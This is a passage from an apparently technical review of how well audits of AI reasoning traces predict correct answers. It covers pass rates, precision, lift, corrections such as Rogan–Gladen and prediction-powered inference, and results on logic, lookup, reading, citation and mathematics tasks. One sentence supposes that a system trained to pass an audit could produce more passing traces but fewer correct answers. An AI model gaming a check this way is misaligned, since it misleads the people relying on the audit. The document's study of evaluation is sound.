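Sampling error makes the last two results even weaker. The test sets had 400, 340 and 367 questions. If we treat the attempts as independent, the rough 95% intervals for lift are 26 to 41 points on ProofWriter, −5 to 13 on BioASQ and −2 to 18 on SARA, so only the ProofWriter interval excludes zero.

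All of this depends on the published accuracy. If a report on SARA gave only the pass rate of 15.2% and the precision of 87.0%, a reader could work out only that 13.2% of all traces passed and had correct answers. The 84.8% that did not pass could have all wrong answers or all correct ones, so accuracy could be anywhere from 13% to 98%. A lower pass rate would make this range wider.

### High precision from an audit that passes very little

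When an audit passes very few traces, its precision is also uncertain. One of the comparison methods in the same paper translated the steps directly into solver code, without a separate search for missing premises. On the tax-law questions it had a precision of 94.1%, the same as the full audit had on ProofWriter. But it passed only 4.8% of traces, or about 17, of which 16 had correct answers. The 95% interval for its precision therefore runs from about 73% to 99%, which includes the overall accuracy of 77.7%. The method also flagged about 94% of the correct answers. On BioASQ, its precision was 72.2%, lower than the overall accuracy of 75.7%.

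A geometry audit gives a more extreme case. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each problem 16 times. For each of 195 problems that the model answered correctly at least once, they chose one trace with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer that another model had scored highly. GPT-5.4 judged separately for each trace whether the problem's premises supported the derivation, without seeing the answer key or the other trace.

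| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 12 | 0 |
| Refuted | 181 | 195 |
| Uncertain | 2 | 0 |

If "supported" counts as a pass and every other verdict as a flag, precision is 100%. Lift is also large, at 52 points, because 48% of the flagged traces (183 of 378) had correct answers. Yet the verdicts barely helped in choosing between the two answers to a problem. Yue and Qu scored each verdict in a way that included the critic's confidence, and the two traces tied on 177 of the 195 problems. The correct trace scored higher on 16 and lower on 2. If a coin toss settled the ties, the critic would pick the correct answer 53.6% of the time.

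Precision and lift are high here because the few passes were all correct. Choosing an answer requires a difference between the two traces, and on most problems the critic refuted both. For a pass-or-flag audit, this ability depends on *s* − *f*, known as Youden's index. A random correct attempt beats a random wrong one outright when the first passes and the second doesn't. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is:

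AUROC = ½ + (*s* − *f*)/2

In the geometry audit, *s* was 6.2% and *f* was zero, so the AUROC was 0.53. The same formula gives 0.72 for the ProofWriter results above, 0.52 for BioASQ and 0.53 for SARA.

None of the 195 wrong answers passed, but the true false-pass rate was probably not exactly zero, and the 95% interval reaches about 2%. The critic may also have been too strict, since about 12% of its refutations involved facts about the figure that the text description didn't fully settle. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, and a second model agreed with 33 of 34, but these were selected cases, so they don't give an overall error rate. By design, the experiment used equal numbers of correct and wrong traces, so the 52-point lift would not apply to ordinary use, where the mix would be different.

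### Ranking systems by pass rate

If two systems have the same *s* and *f*, the pass rate ranks them correctly as long as *s* is larger than *f*. Subtracting one pass rate from the other gives:

difference in pass rate = (*s* − *f*) × difference in accuracy

The ranking can fail when the systems have different rates, as the two models in the first section did. Suppose we check two more invented systems, X and Y, on the same questions in one audit.

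| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| True-pass rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-pass rate | 30% | 50% |
| Passed and correct | 56% | 54% |
| Passed and wrong | 9% | 20% |
| Pass rate | 65% | 74% |
| Precision | 86% | 73% |
| Accuracy among flagged traces | 40% | 23% |

Y gives fewer correct answers but has the higher pass rate, mainly because the verifier accepts more of its wrong ones. This could happen if Y writes more plausible reasoning when it is wrong. With X's true-pass and false-pass rates, only 60% of Y's traces would pass, and the pass rates would rank the two models correctly. A smaller difference than the one in the table would still hide X's higher accuracy. If Y had the same true-pass rate as X, a false-pass rate of 42.5%, compared with X's 30%, would make their pass rates equal.

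*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind on real questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. A judge model read each question and the reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. It judged the reasoning as a whole rather than step by step, but the algebra is the same.

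On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, passed 69.9% of Gemma 3's traces and 82.6% of Qwen's. In a labelled sample, it passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked Qwen above Gemma 3, even though Gemma 3 was more accurate.

The *VeriCoT* results show a smaller reversal between two differently trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. On ProofWriter, one version passed the check 24.6% of the time and was 47.3% accurate, while the other passed 23.2% of the time and was 51.1% accurate. By calculation, the check passed 37% of each version's correct answers, but it passed 13% of the first version's wrong answers and 9% of the second's. The pass rates differ by about six traces out of 400, so this reversal could be due to chance.

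### Correcting a pass rate

Solving the pass-rate formula for accuracy gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*A* = (*P* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

For system X, this gives (0.65 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30), or 0.70, which is the true accuracy. In practice, someone has to estimate *s* and *f* from a set of audited attempts with graded answers, and errors in those estimates lead to errors in the calculated accuracy. If *f* were really 0.40, the same pass rate of 65% would mean an accuracy of 62.5%.

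Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an uncorrected pass rate overstates accuracy when accuracy is below *f*/(1 − *s* + *f*) and understates it when accuracy is above that threshold. X's accuracy is above its threshold of 60%, so its pass rate is too low. Y's accuracy is below its threshold of 83%, so its pass rate is too high.

The correction divides by *s* − *f*, so it magnifies every error when the audit barely separates correct answers from wrong ones. On BioASQ, *s* − *f* was about 4.7 percentage points. Even if *s* and *f* were known exactly, a pass rate measured on 340 traces would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2.4 points, and the corrected accuracy would have a standard error of about 51 points. On ProofWriter, the same calculation with 400 traces gives a standard error of about 5.5 points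 for the corrected accuracy. When *P* is below *f*, the formula gives a negative accuracy.

Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. It starts with the pass rate on a large unlabelled set and adds the gap between accuracy and pass rate in the labelled sample:

*A* = pass rate (unlabelled) + [accuracy (labelled) − pass rate (labelled)]

Suppose 65% of X's unlabelled traces pass, and in a labelled sample 66% pass and 72% have correct answers. Adding the labelled sample's 6-point difference to 65% gives an estimated accuracy of 71%. This method doesn't need separate estimates of *s* and *f*.

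A refinement called PPI++ starts from the accuracy in the labelled sample and uses the audit only to adjust it. If the labelled sample happened to contain more passing traces than the unlabelled set, its accuracy is probably a little high too, so the method lowers it:

*A* = accuracy (labelled) + *λ* × [pass rate (unlabelled) − pass rate (labelled)]

The weight *λ* is larger when verdicts are more closely related to correctness. With *λ* = 1 the formula is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with *λ* = 0 it does not use the audit. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

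Their variance formulas also show how many labels an audit like X's would save. The table gives the number of labelled attempts needed for a 95% interval 10 points wide, assuming a random labelled sample and unlimited unlabelled traces.

| Method for estimating X's accuracy | Labelled attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Grade a random sample and ignore the audit | about 320 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | about 1,080 |
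| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | about 350 |
| PPI++ with the best *λ* (0.46) | about 250 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does badly because it uses the labelled sample only to estimate *s* and *f*, and ignores the accuracy measured on that sample. Even the best method saves only about a quarter of the grading, although X's audit is useful. In general, the share of labels that PPI++ can save is the square of the correlation between verdict and correctness. Calculated from the derived tables above, that share is about 15% for ProofWriter, 0.5% for SARA and 0.2% for BioASQ. For an audit with those rates on BioASQ, grading a sample of answers would be the sensible way to estimate accuracy.

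Lee and colleagues also compared corrected judge scores with grading alone. If an audit is equally likely to flag a correct answer as to pass a wrong one, their condition implies that the Rogan–Gladen correction can beat grading alone only if the audit passes at least 85% of correct answers and flags at least 85% of wrong ones. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

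One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that the labelled sample can have a different accuracy from the system's ordinary output. Researchers often collect extra wrong answers to measure false passes. Suppose half the labelled attempts for X have wrong answers. At X's rates, 55% of all the labelled attempts would pass, which is 5 points higher than their accuracy. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 5 points from X's ordinary pass rate and estimate its accuracy at 60%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 70%. But the correction works only if *s* and *f* are the same in the labelled sample as in the ordinary output.

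An estimate also needs an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the pass rate and the labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points, estimated GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs, and used those rates to correct the result for 65,704 pairs. Because comments on the same paper are related, it calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, while also varying the estimated error rates. It still had to assume that the error rates were constant across all the pairs. An audit with several attempts at each question should resample whole questions, because those attempts are related too.

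### Why the rates need checking for each system and task

Values of *s* and *f* measured on one system or task may not hold for another, even with the same verifier and instructions, because the verifier reads different reasoning. Some errors are easier to notice than others, and harder questions may change both rates. Fiedler's estimates show how much the rates can vary for a single judge, Mistral Large.

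| Subject | True-pass rate, Gemma 3 | False-pass rate, Gemma 3 | True-pass rate, Qwen 2.5 | False-pass rate, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 49.1% | 94.7% | 43.1% |
| Biology | 74.6% | 65.2% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Law | 86.2% | 72.1% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| Engineering | 70.5% | 36.3% | 65.0% | 20.4% |

Fiedler corrected both models with rates measured on Qwen alone, which made the biology comparison worse. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but its raw pass rate was 12.7 points lower. After the correction, Gemma came out 33 points lower, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Someone who saw only the corrected figure would have been confident that Qwen was more accurate, when Gemma was.

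Measuring the rates separately removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The interval was this wide because there were too few wrong answers to measure Gemma's false-pass rate well (its interval was 51% to 79%) and *s* − *f* was close to zero. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but overstated Gemma's advantage, estimating it at about 14 points.

Fiedler recommends estimating *s* − *f* for each system, and the difference between systems, before relying on a correction. These estimates can show that two systems should not share rates, but they can't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics, the two models' values of *s* − *f* were not clearly different and their accuracies were nearly equal, yet correcting with Qwen's rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen.

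The *VeriCoT* results allow a similar test with a step-by-step audit. In the main ProofWriter results, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a derived true-pass rate of 56% and a false-pass rate of 11%. For an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the audit passed 21.8% of traces. Correcting that figure with the Claude rates gives an estimated accuracy of 24%, but Qwen's actual accuracy was 47.5%. The Claude true-pass rate was much too high for Qwen, because the audit passed only 35% of Qwen's correct answers.

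A small labelled sample from each new system can catch such failures. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a rule that predicts a high-quality reference rating from a cheap judge's score, then test whether the rule's average error on each new system is zero. If it isn't, they either refit the rule or report no quality level for that system. They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-5 providing the reference ratings. The rule also worked for three variants of the original system but overrated one that they had instructed to be unhelpful. Because the reference ratings came from another model, the experiment is a better test of the statistical method than of agreement with people.

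### When a proxy can replace the outcome

Medical researchers have long faced a version of this problem. A trial that waits to see whether patients live longer may take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size or blood pressure, which they expect to predict the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test for whether treatments differ on it is also a valid test for whether they differ on the true outcome (as explained in Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). The main requirement is that the surrogate captures all of the treatment's effect on the outcome, so that once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received should not improve the prediction.

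For an audit, the treatment is the choice of system, the surrogate is the verdict and the outcome is a correct answer. Prentice's requirement then means that a passed trace must be equally likely to have a correct answer whichever system wrote it, and so must a flagged trace. If this holds and lift is positive, the pass rate ranks the systems correctly, because:

difference in accuracy = lift × difference in pass rate

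X and Y break the requirement, since their precisions are 86% and 73%.

This is a different assumption from the one behind the Rogan–Gladen correction. Prentice's requirement is that the chance of a correct answer given the verdict is the same for every system, while the correction assumes that the chance of a pass given whether the answer is correct is the same. Either is enough for a correct ranking, but they can't both hold for two systems with different accuracies unless the audit is perfect. Neither holds in the ProofWriter results. Qwen's actual accuracy is 47.5%, but applying the Claude system's precision and flagged accuracy to Qwen's pass rate predicts 68%, and applying the Claude system's true-pass and false-pass rates predicts 24%.

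Predicting the outcome for individual patients is not enough to meet the requirement. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Patients whose tumours disappear completely after drug treatment before surgery tend to live longer. But in randomised trials, treatments that made tumours disappear more often did not bring the improvement in survival that this association suggested. Guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, quoted by Weir and Taylor, says that an association among patients is not sufficient and recommends combining many trials to see whether treatment effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome.

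A surrogate measure can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* calls a classic example, drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. A system trained or selected to pass an audit could similarly produce more traces that pass but fewer correct answers.

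Testing an audit at this level means comparing many pairs of systems and checking whether the one with the higher pass rate is usually more accurate. Fiedler's data allow a small version of this test, with one pair of models, four subjects and two judges. Gemma 3 was the more accurate model in every subject, although the difference in mathematics was only 0.3 points. It had the higher pass rate in three of the eight combinations of subject and judge.

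## What published audits found, by kind of task

Published studies disagree about how well support predicts a correct answer, and much of the disagreement is between kinds of task. Lift was 36 points when a model had to look up a value in a long text, and −6 points on multiple-choice questions about scientific papers. The studies also used different models, verifiers and sample sizes, so comparisons between tasks are rough.

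### Looking up a value in a long text

Karim and colleagues ran their audit on a task that involves almost no reasoning. A typical prompt assigns the value "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, then asks for the first key's value. They tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 300 prompts at each of two distances, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
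|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 98.3% | 87.0% |
| Pass rate | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Precision | 100% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy among flagged traces | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Lift | 3.0 points | 35.8 points |
| True-pass rate (derived) | 56% | 77% |
| False-pass rate (derived) | 0% | 3% |

At 2,048 tokens, the pass rate and the accuracies of passed and flagged traces imply an overall accuracy of 88.3%, slightly above the published 87.0%, probably because the audit covered only some of the 300 attempts. The percentages fit 199 passed traces with 198 correct answers and 91 flagged traces with 58 correct, which leaves ten attempts without a verdict.

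On those counts, the check flagged 33 of the 34 wrong answers that had a verdict. This is the paper's strongest result, and it makes a pass at this distance very good evidence that an answer is right. A flag is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong, because most flagged answers were right.

The result at 1,024 tokens is weak evidence because the model made so few mistakes. The flagged group contained about four wrong answers and the passed group none. If the audit had assigned its flags at random, all four would have been in the flagged group about 4% of the time.

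From 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy fell by 11. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have thought the model was doing better. The pass rate rose because the true-pass rate, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted, went from 56% to 77%.

The recall experiment described earlier, which used a fixed target of 0.75, shows how unstable the pass rate can be. With 200 traces at each distance, the audit passed 66% at 512 tokens, none at 1,024 and all at 2,048. The pass rate followed the verifier's average probability, which was just above the target at 512 tokens, just below it at 1,024 and well above it at 2,048. Prompts built from one template probably get very similar probabilities, so a small shift can move a whole batch across the target. An audit that passes everything or nothing can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

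On lookup tasks, whether the reasoning is supported closely tracks whether the answer is correct, because the main claim in the trace is also the answer. If the text establishes that the first key's value is "apple", then "apple" is correct, with no further inference that could go wrong. Lucky guesses are rare because the lookup tasks in the paper have about 50 possible values. When a model fails, it usually reports a competing value from the same prompt, which a verifier can check against the line that gives the right one.

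The fixed template also makes all the prompts at one distance about equally hard, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the 36-point lift. But an ordinary text search could do this task, so few people need an audit for it.

### Reading comprehension

The same paper tested the audit on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories. Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, answered the questions under three conditions: plain, with retrieval, and with "checkpoints", which repeat information near the question.

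| | Plain | Retrieval | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 369 | 378 | 383 |
| Pass rate | 21.1% | 25.1% | 24.0% |
| Precision | 83.3% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy among flagged traces | 61.5% | 60.4% | 59.5% |
| Lift | 21.8 points | 20.6 points | 23.2 points |
| True-pass rate (derived) | 27% | 31% | 31% |
| False-pass rate (derived) | 10% | 14% | 12% |

A lift of about 22 points is useful and not due to chance. If the attempts are independent, the 95% interval for the plain version is about 12 to 32 points. But the audit flagged most of the correct answers. Out of every 100 answers in the plain version, using only those that passed would avoid about 30 of the 34 wrong answers and lose about 49 of the 66 right ones.

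The relation is looser than in the lookup task for at least two reasons. First, many answers depend on an inference that the text never states. Karim and colleagues used a more lenient verifier for this reason, but its average probability was about 0.40 in the plain version, far below the target of 0.75. Second, each question has four options, so a model that misunderstands the passage still has a fair chance of choosing the right one.

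Changing the audit's settings made little difference to the lift. With targets from 0.65 to 0.80, lift stayed between 20 and 26 points in all three conditions, while the pass rate ranged from 16% to 29%. The main results require a trace to pass under all four ways of removing the evidence. When a trace had to pass under only one, lift ranged from 18 to 25 points. The removal method did affect the pass rate, which in the plain version was 22.8% when the audit removed all the evidence and 29.3% when it deleted only the cited passages.

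These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one lucky setting, but they can't explain why passed answers were more accurate, because every setting used the same questions and the same model. A question whose answer appears in a single clear sentence is easier both to answer and to support. Passed answers could therefore be more accurate even if the audit couldn't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same question. Karim and colleagues don't report taking several traces per question or comparing questions of equal difficulty, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

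### Questions about scientific papers

*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) found almost no relation between whether the cited pages supported an answer and whether the answer was correct. Its system used Claude Sonnet 5 to answer research questions by finding papers in a pool of 27,487 and citing the page, table or figure that contained the answer. The same model then checked each answer using only the text of the cited pages. It was instructed to treat a claim as unsupported if the pages didn't state it, even if the claim was true. This check is narrower than a full reasoning audit because it covers the answer but not every reasoning step.

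| Type of answer | Correct when supported | Correct when unsupported | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 22 of 25 (88%) | 15 of 16 (94%) | −6 points |
| Free text | 8 of 14 (57%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +15 points |

The samples are too small to show which group is more accurate. If one more of the unsupported multiple-choice answers had been wrong, their accuracy would have been 87.5%, just below that of the supported ones. For free text, one fewer correct answer in the supported group and one more in the unsupported group would have made both 50%. A rough 95% interval for the multiple-choice lift runs from −24 to +18 points, so the study rules out a very strong relation but not a modest one. Chauhan adds that support seemed to predict correctness in an earlier version of the system, which is another reason not to rely on samples this small.

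The more important finding is that 15 of the 16 unsupported multiple-choice answers were right. Several things could explain this:

- **The model remembered the result.** The papers are machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025, and the model may have seen them, or discussions of them, in training. Chauhan considers this a real possibility.
- **The model read the right page but cited another.** It usually had the whole paper in front of it, while the checker saw only the cited pages. On average, fewer than half of the locations it cited matched the reference locations, although some mismatches came from differences between copies of a paper.
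- **The answer was in an image.** The system also read tables and figures from pictures of the pages. The checker saw only extracted text, so it could miss evidence that the system had really used.
- **The options helped.** A model can sometimes rule out wrong options without finding the passage that proves the right one.

One question was about an equation missing from the extracted text, so the model couldn't have got its answer by reading the equation there. As Chauhan revised the prompts, the system answered the question correctly, then incorrectly, then correctly again.

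**Blocking the unsupported answers cut accuracy from 0.902 to 0.537.** The system had answered 37 of 41 multiple-choice questions correctly. The check blocked 16 answers, 15 of which were correct, leaving 22 correct out of 41. The competition scores a blank the same as a wrong answer, so blocking could never raise the score. A different scoring rule would not have made this check useful for multiple choice either, because 88% of the remaining answers were correct, slightly below the original 90%.

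In biomedical research, too, AI models sometimes cite real sources that don't support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) had AI agents search medical databases and answer unsettled research questions. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations pointed to papers or trials that don't exist. Among the 4,649 real citations that a judge model could assess, 15.9% did not support the claim they accompanied. With a second judge model from a different company, the figure was 10.6%. In a small check, human reviewers without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the models did and agreed with them only moderately, so the true rate could be lower.

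One answer in that study said that a vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, but it cited a paper on eye disease that doesn't mention any vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the answer named the right trial. An audit should flag the citation, but the flag would not be evidence against the claim.

Jeong's questions have no answer key, so the study can't measure accuracy. It compares bad citations with a separate judgment of whether the answer as a whole supports its claims with real evidence. Across 879 answers, the two had no detectable relation (risk ratio 1.07, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.31, where 1 means no relation). Answers usually contained several citations, and 73% of those that met the evidence criterion despite a bad citation also had a citation that supported its claim. An audit that flags an answer for one bad citation would therefore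 flag many answers that have good evidence elsewhere.

### How unsupported steps end in correct answers

In the GRACE benchmark by Pham and colleagues, 49.5% of traces with an unsupported step still reached the correct answer. This is the accuracy of the traces that a perfect audit would flag. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the traces that such an audit would pass, so the 49.5% figure alone doesn't show how much support matters.

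The half of the benchmark drawn from logic exams allows a rough comparison. In that half, 47.3% of traces with an unsupported step were right, while average performance on the two exam sets was 69% to 71%. That average is probably close to ordinary accuracy, since the questions are multiple choice. If so, fully supported traces were right more than 69% of the time, which is over 20 points higher than traces with an unsupported step. In the other half, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, 51.6% of traces with an unsupported step were right, and average performance was 60% to 62%. This smaller gap is harder to interpret because the average includes partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer.

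These figures are based on human labels, so they describe what a very good verifier could achieve. Because the benchmark consists of hard cases, the relation may be stronger in ordinary use.

The paper describes two ways a trace can recover from an unsupported step. One is **outside knowledge**. A model had to name the main airport of the city where a footballer's team is based. The supplied passages named the team but not its city. The model filled the gap from memory, writing without support from the passages that the team is based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered "Stockholm Arlanda Airport".

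The other is **self-correction**. One exam question stated that someone commits fraud by selling an item they know to be defective while telling the buyer it is sound. It then described a man who sold a bicycle with bad brakes while knowing very little about its condition, and asked what was wrong with calling this fraud. In its first step, the model accepted the accusation. In the next, it noted that knowing little about the bicycle is different from knowing it is defective, and it chose the right option. An audit that requires every step to pass would flag this trace for a mistake the model had already fixed.

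A trace with unsupported steps can also reach the correct answer in two other ways. Examples are easy to construct, although Pham and colleagues don't give any. A **harmless step** is one that the answer doesn't need. If the trace about the Harwick Bridge toll also said that the abolition vote was unpopular, which no passage mentions, the answer would still be 25 years. **Cancelling errors** are mistakes that undo each other, as when the trace puts both the opening and the vote one year too early. This takes some luck with numbers but is much easier on a yes-or-no question, because reversing the logic twice restores the original answer.

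An audit can reduce some of these mismatches by checking only the steps that the final answer relies on. It can then ignore the remark about the unpopular vote, and perhaps also an early mistake that the model later rejected. It would still flag the outside knowledge in the airport answer, because that answer relies on the unsupported step. That flag is useful to someone who wants to know whether the documents establish the answer, but it may be of little help to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

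### Mathematics

In mathematics, a model usually has to work out its answer from a short problem, with no long document to quote. The support for each step comes from the problem, earlier steps and standard mathematical facts. Most studies therefore check whether each step is correct, and count a missing justification as one kind of error.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions for *ProcessBench* from twelve open models that are far weaker than current ones. Experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first error in each solution. The sample had 200 correct and 200 wrong answers to grade-school problems, and 500 of each for each of three harder problem sets. The share of correct answers with an error in the reasoning rose steeply with difficulty.

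A verifier that always agreed with the experts would flag all of those solutions. The last two columns show what percentage of all the solutions it flagged would still have correct answers, first in the balanced sample and then for a model that gets 80% of its answers right.

| Problems | Correct answers with an error in the trace | Accuracy among flagged traces, balanced sample (derived) | Accuracy among flagged traces, 80% accurate model (derived) |
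|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 3% | 12% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 16% | 43% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 32.2% | 24% | 56% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 34% | 67% |

Precision would be 100% in every row, so the lift is 100 minus the figure in each of the last two columns. On Omni-MATH, the lift falls from 66 points in the balanced sample to 33 for the more accurate model. Two-thirds of that model's flagged answers would be right, even though every flag pointed to a real error. The calculation assumes that the more accurate model would have just as many errors behind its correct answers, which may not be true.

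The perfect precision partly results from the study's design. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions, under 1% of cases, that had a wrong answer but no error the experts could find. They also dropped about 30% of solutions because the experts couldn't agree. The experts had the reference answers, which may have made them search harder for mistakes when an answer was wrong. Still, it seems reasonable to conclude that wrong answers in mathematics nearly always come with an error somewhere in the solution, and that correct answers can also come from unsound reasoning.

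Newer models still make such errors, but the rate depends on the problems. Yeadon and colleagues collected physics traces from frontier models in 2026, and about 16% of the traces with correct answers contained an error. That is much lower than the figure for Omni-MATH, but the subject and the rules for counting errors differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much models have improved.

#### How much depends on the verifier

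Expert labels set an upper limit that automatic verifiers may not reach. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps. Their labelling was close to a check for support, because a step failed if it was wrong, relied on an earlier mistake, or used a result without enough justification.

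Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended response, so many have no short answer to grade. The study instead measures whether verifiers can identify solutions in which every step is sound. Its published averages fit a split of 42 sound and 158 flawed solutions, so one can calculate how many of each a verifier passed.

| Verifier | Sound solutions passed, of 42 (derived) | Flawed solutions passed, of 158 (derived) | Share of passed solutions that were sound (derived) |
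|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 15 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 126 | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41 | 132 | 24% |

The weak verifiers passed most solutions. GPT-4.1 would pass 84% of them, although only 21% were sound. A pass from GPT-4.1 would raise the chance that a solution is sound from 21% to 25%, which hardly justifies running the check. A pass from GPT-5 would raise it to 78%. These models are more than a year old and current ones may do better, but the comparison shows that a weak relation in a published study can result from a weak verifier rather than from the task.

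The mistakes that verifiers missed were often unsupported steps. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it for only one value. The human experts rejected the step, but the open verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without flagging the gap. A claim like this may be true, so a verifier that checks only whether the step looks right can easily accept it.

Giving the verifier more computation sometimes helps. When Pandit and colleagues let gpt-oss-120B reason for longer, its score for judging steps rose from 61 to 75 out of 100. Taking a majority vote over many quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Voting did help in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), which used the easier ProcessBench problems. One 32-billion-parameter model in that paper scored 75.5 when it read each solution as a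 whole, 78.6 when it checked every step separately, and 82.8 when it also took votes on each step.

#### Real errors and false flags

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* also compares step checking with judging the whole solution on mathematics, science and coding problems. When the verifier accepted every step, the final answer was usually right, with false-positive rates of 3.5% to 3.8%. But step checking rejected more correct answers than judging the whole solution did.

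When a verifier rejects a correct answer, it may have found a real error that didn't affect the answer, or it may have wrongly flagged a sound step. Someone has to read the flagged steps to tell which happened, because the final answer matches the answer key in both cases.

The expert labels from the two mathematics benchmarks give a rough idea of the mix. In the derived figures above, GPT-5 caught 94% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 14% of sound ones. Suppose that a verifier with those rates read the correct answers in ProcessBench:

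| Problems | Correct answers flagged for a real error | Correct answers flagged by mistake | Share of these flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3% | 14% | 19% |
| Omni-MATH | 49% | 7% | 88% |

The verifier would probably raise fewer false flags on grade-school problems than on olympiad proofs, so the first row is likely too pessimistic. The direction of the contrast should still hold. On easy problems, a larger share of the flags on correct answers will be the verifier's mistakes, and a better verifier would increase the lift. On very hard problems, most of these flags will identify real errors, and even a perfect verifier would flag about half of the correct answers to Omni-MATH.

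A low lift may mean that the audit works badly because most of its flags are false. But if most of the flags are real, the audit works well, and correct answers are a poor test of sound reasoning on that task.

The geometry audit in the previous section is hard to classify. The human reviews suggest that many of its flags on correct answers pointed to real errors, but the reviews covered too few cases to estimate what proportion did.

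### Prediction across several domains

Most of these studies cover one kind of task, so differences between their results could come from the models or the verifiers rather than the kind of task. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* covers tasks from five domains. It tests whether reasoning traces can reveal wrong answers better than its baseline, which counts how many responses agree.

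The paper's method for scoring traces improved F1 modestly over the agreement count, by about 5% on average. F1 combines the share of wrong answers a method catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The method also compares several traces for each question, so the result doesn't show how well an audit of a single trace would do. The modest gain suggests that sampling the model again, without checking any steps, can provide much of the available information about whether an answer is wrong.

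### Task features that favour a strong relation

The features in the table below are inferred from a handful of studies, most of which tested one or two models. No study varied these features one at a time, and several tend to occur together. A lookup task, for example, has a short trace, has its answer in the text, and is hard to get right by guessing.

The logic puzzles in the *VeriCoT* tests had only two possible answers, which should make lucky guesses common, yet the lift was 33 points. The puzzles include every fact and rule needed to solve them, which may have mattered more than the number of options. On biomedical questions, where a model may know the answer from training, the lift in the same audit was under 4 points.

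| Feature of the task | Why it should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is a claim that the text states directly | Checking the claim is nearly the same as checking the answer | Karim and colleagues: lift of 36 points on lookup at 2,048 tokens, about 22 on reading comprehension |
| The model can't know the answer without the supplied text | Answers from memory can be right without support | Chauhan: 15 of 16 unsupported multiple-choice answers were right |
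| A guess is unlikely to be right | Bad reasoning rarely ends in a correct answer | Lookup tasks with about 50 possible values; the logic puzzles are an exception |
| The problems are easy enough that correct answers usually have sound traces | Fewer flags fall on correct answers | Zheng and colleagues: errors behind 3.5% of correct answers on the easiest problems and 51.8% on the hardest |
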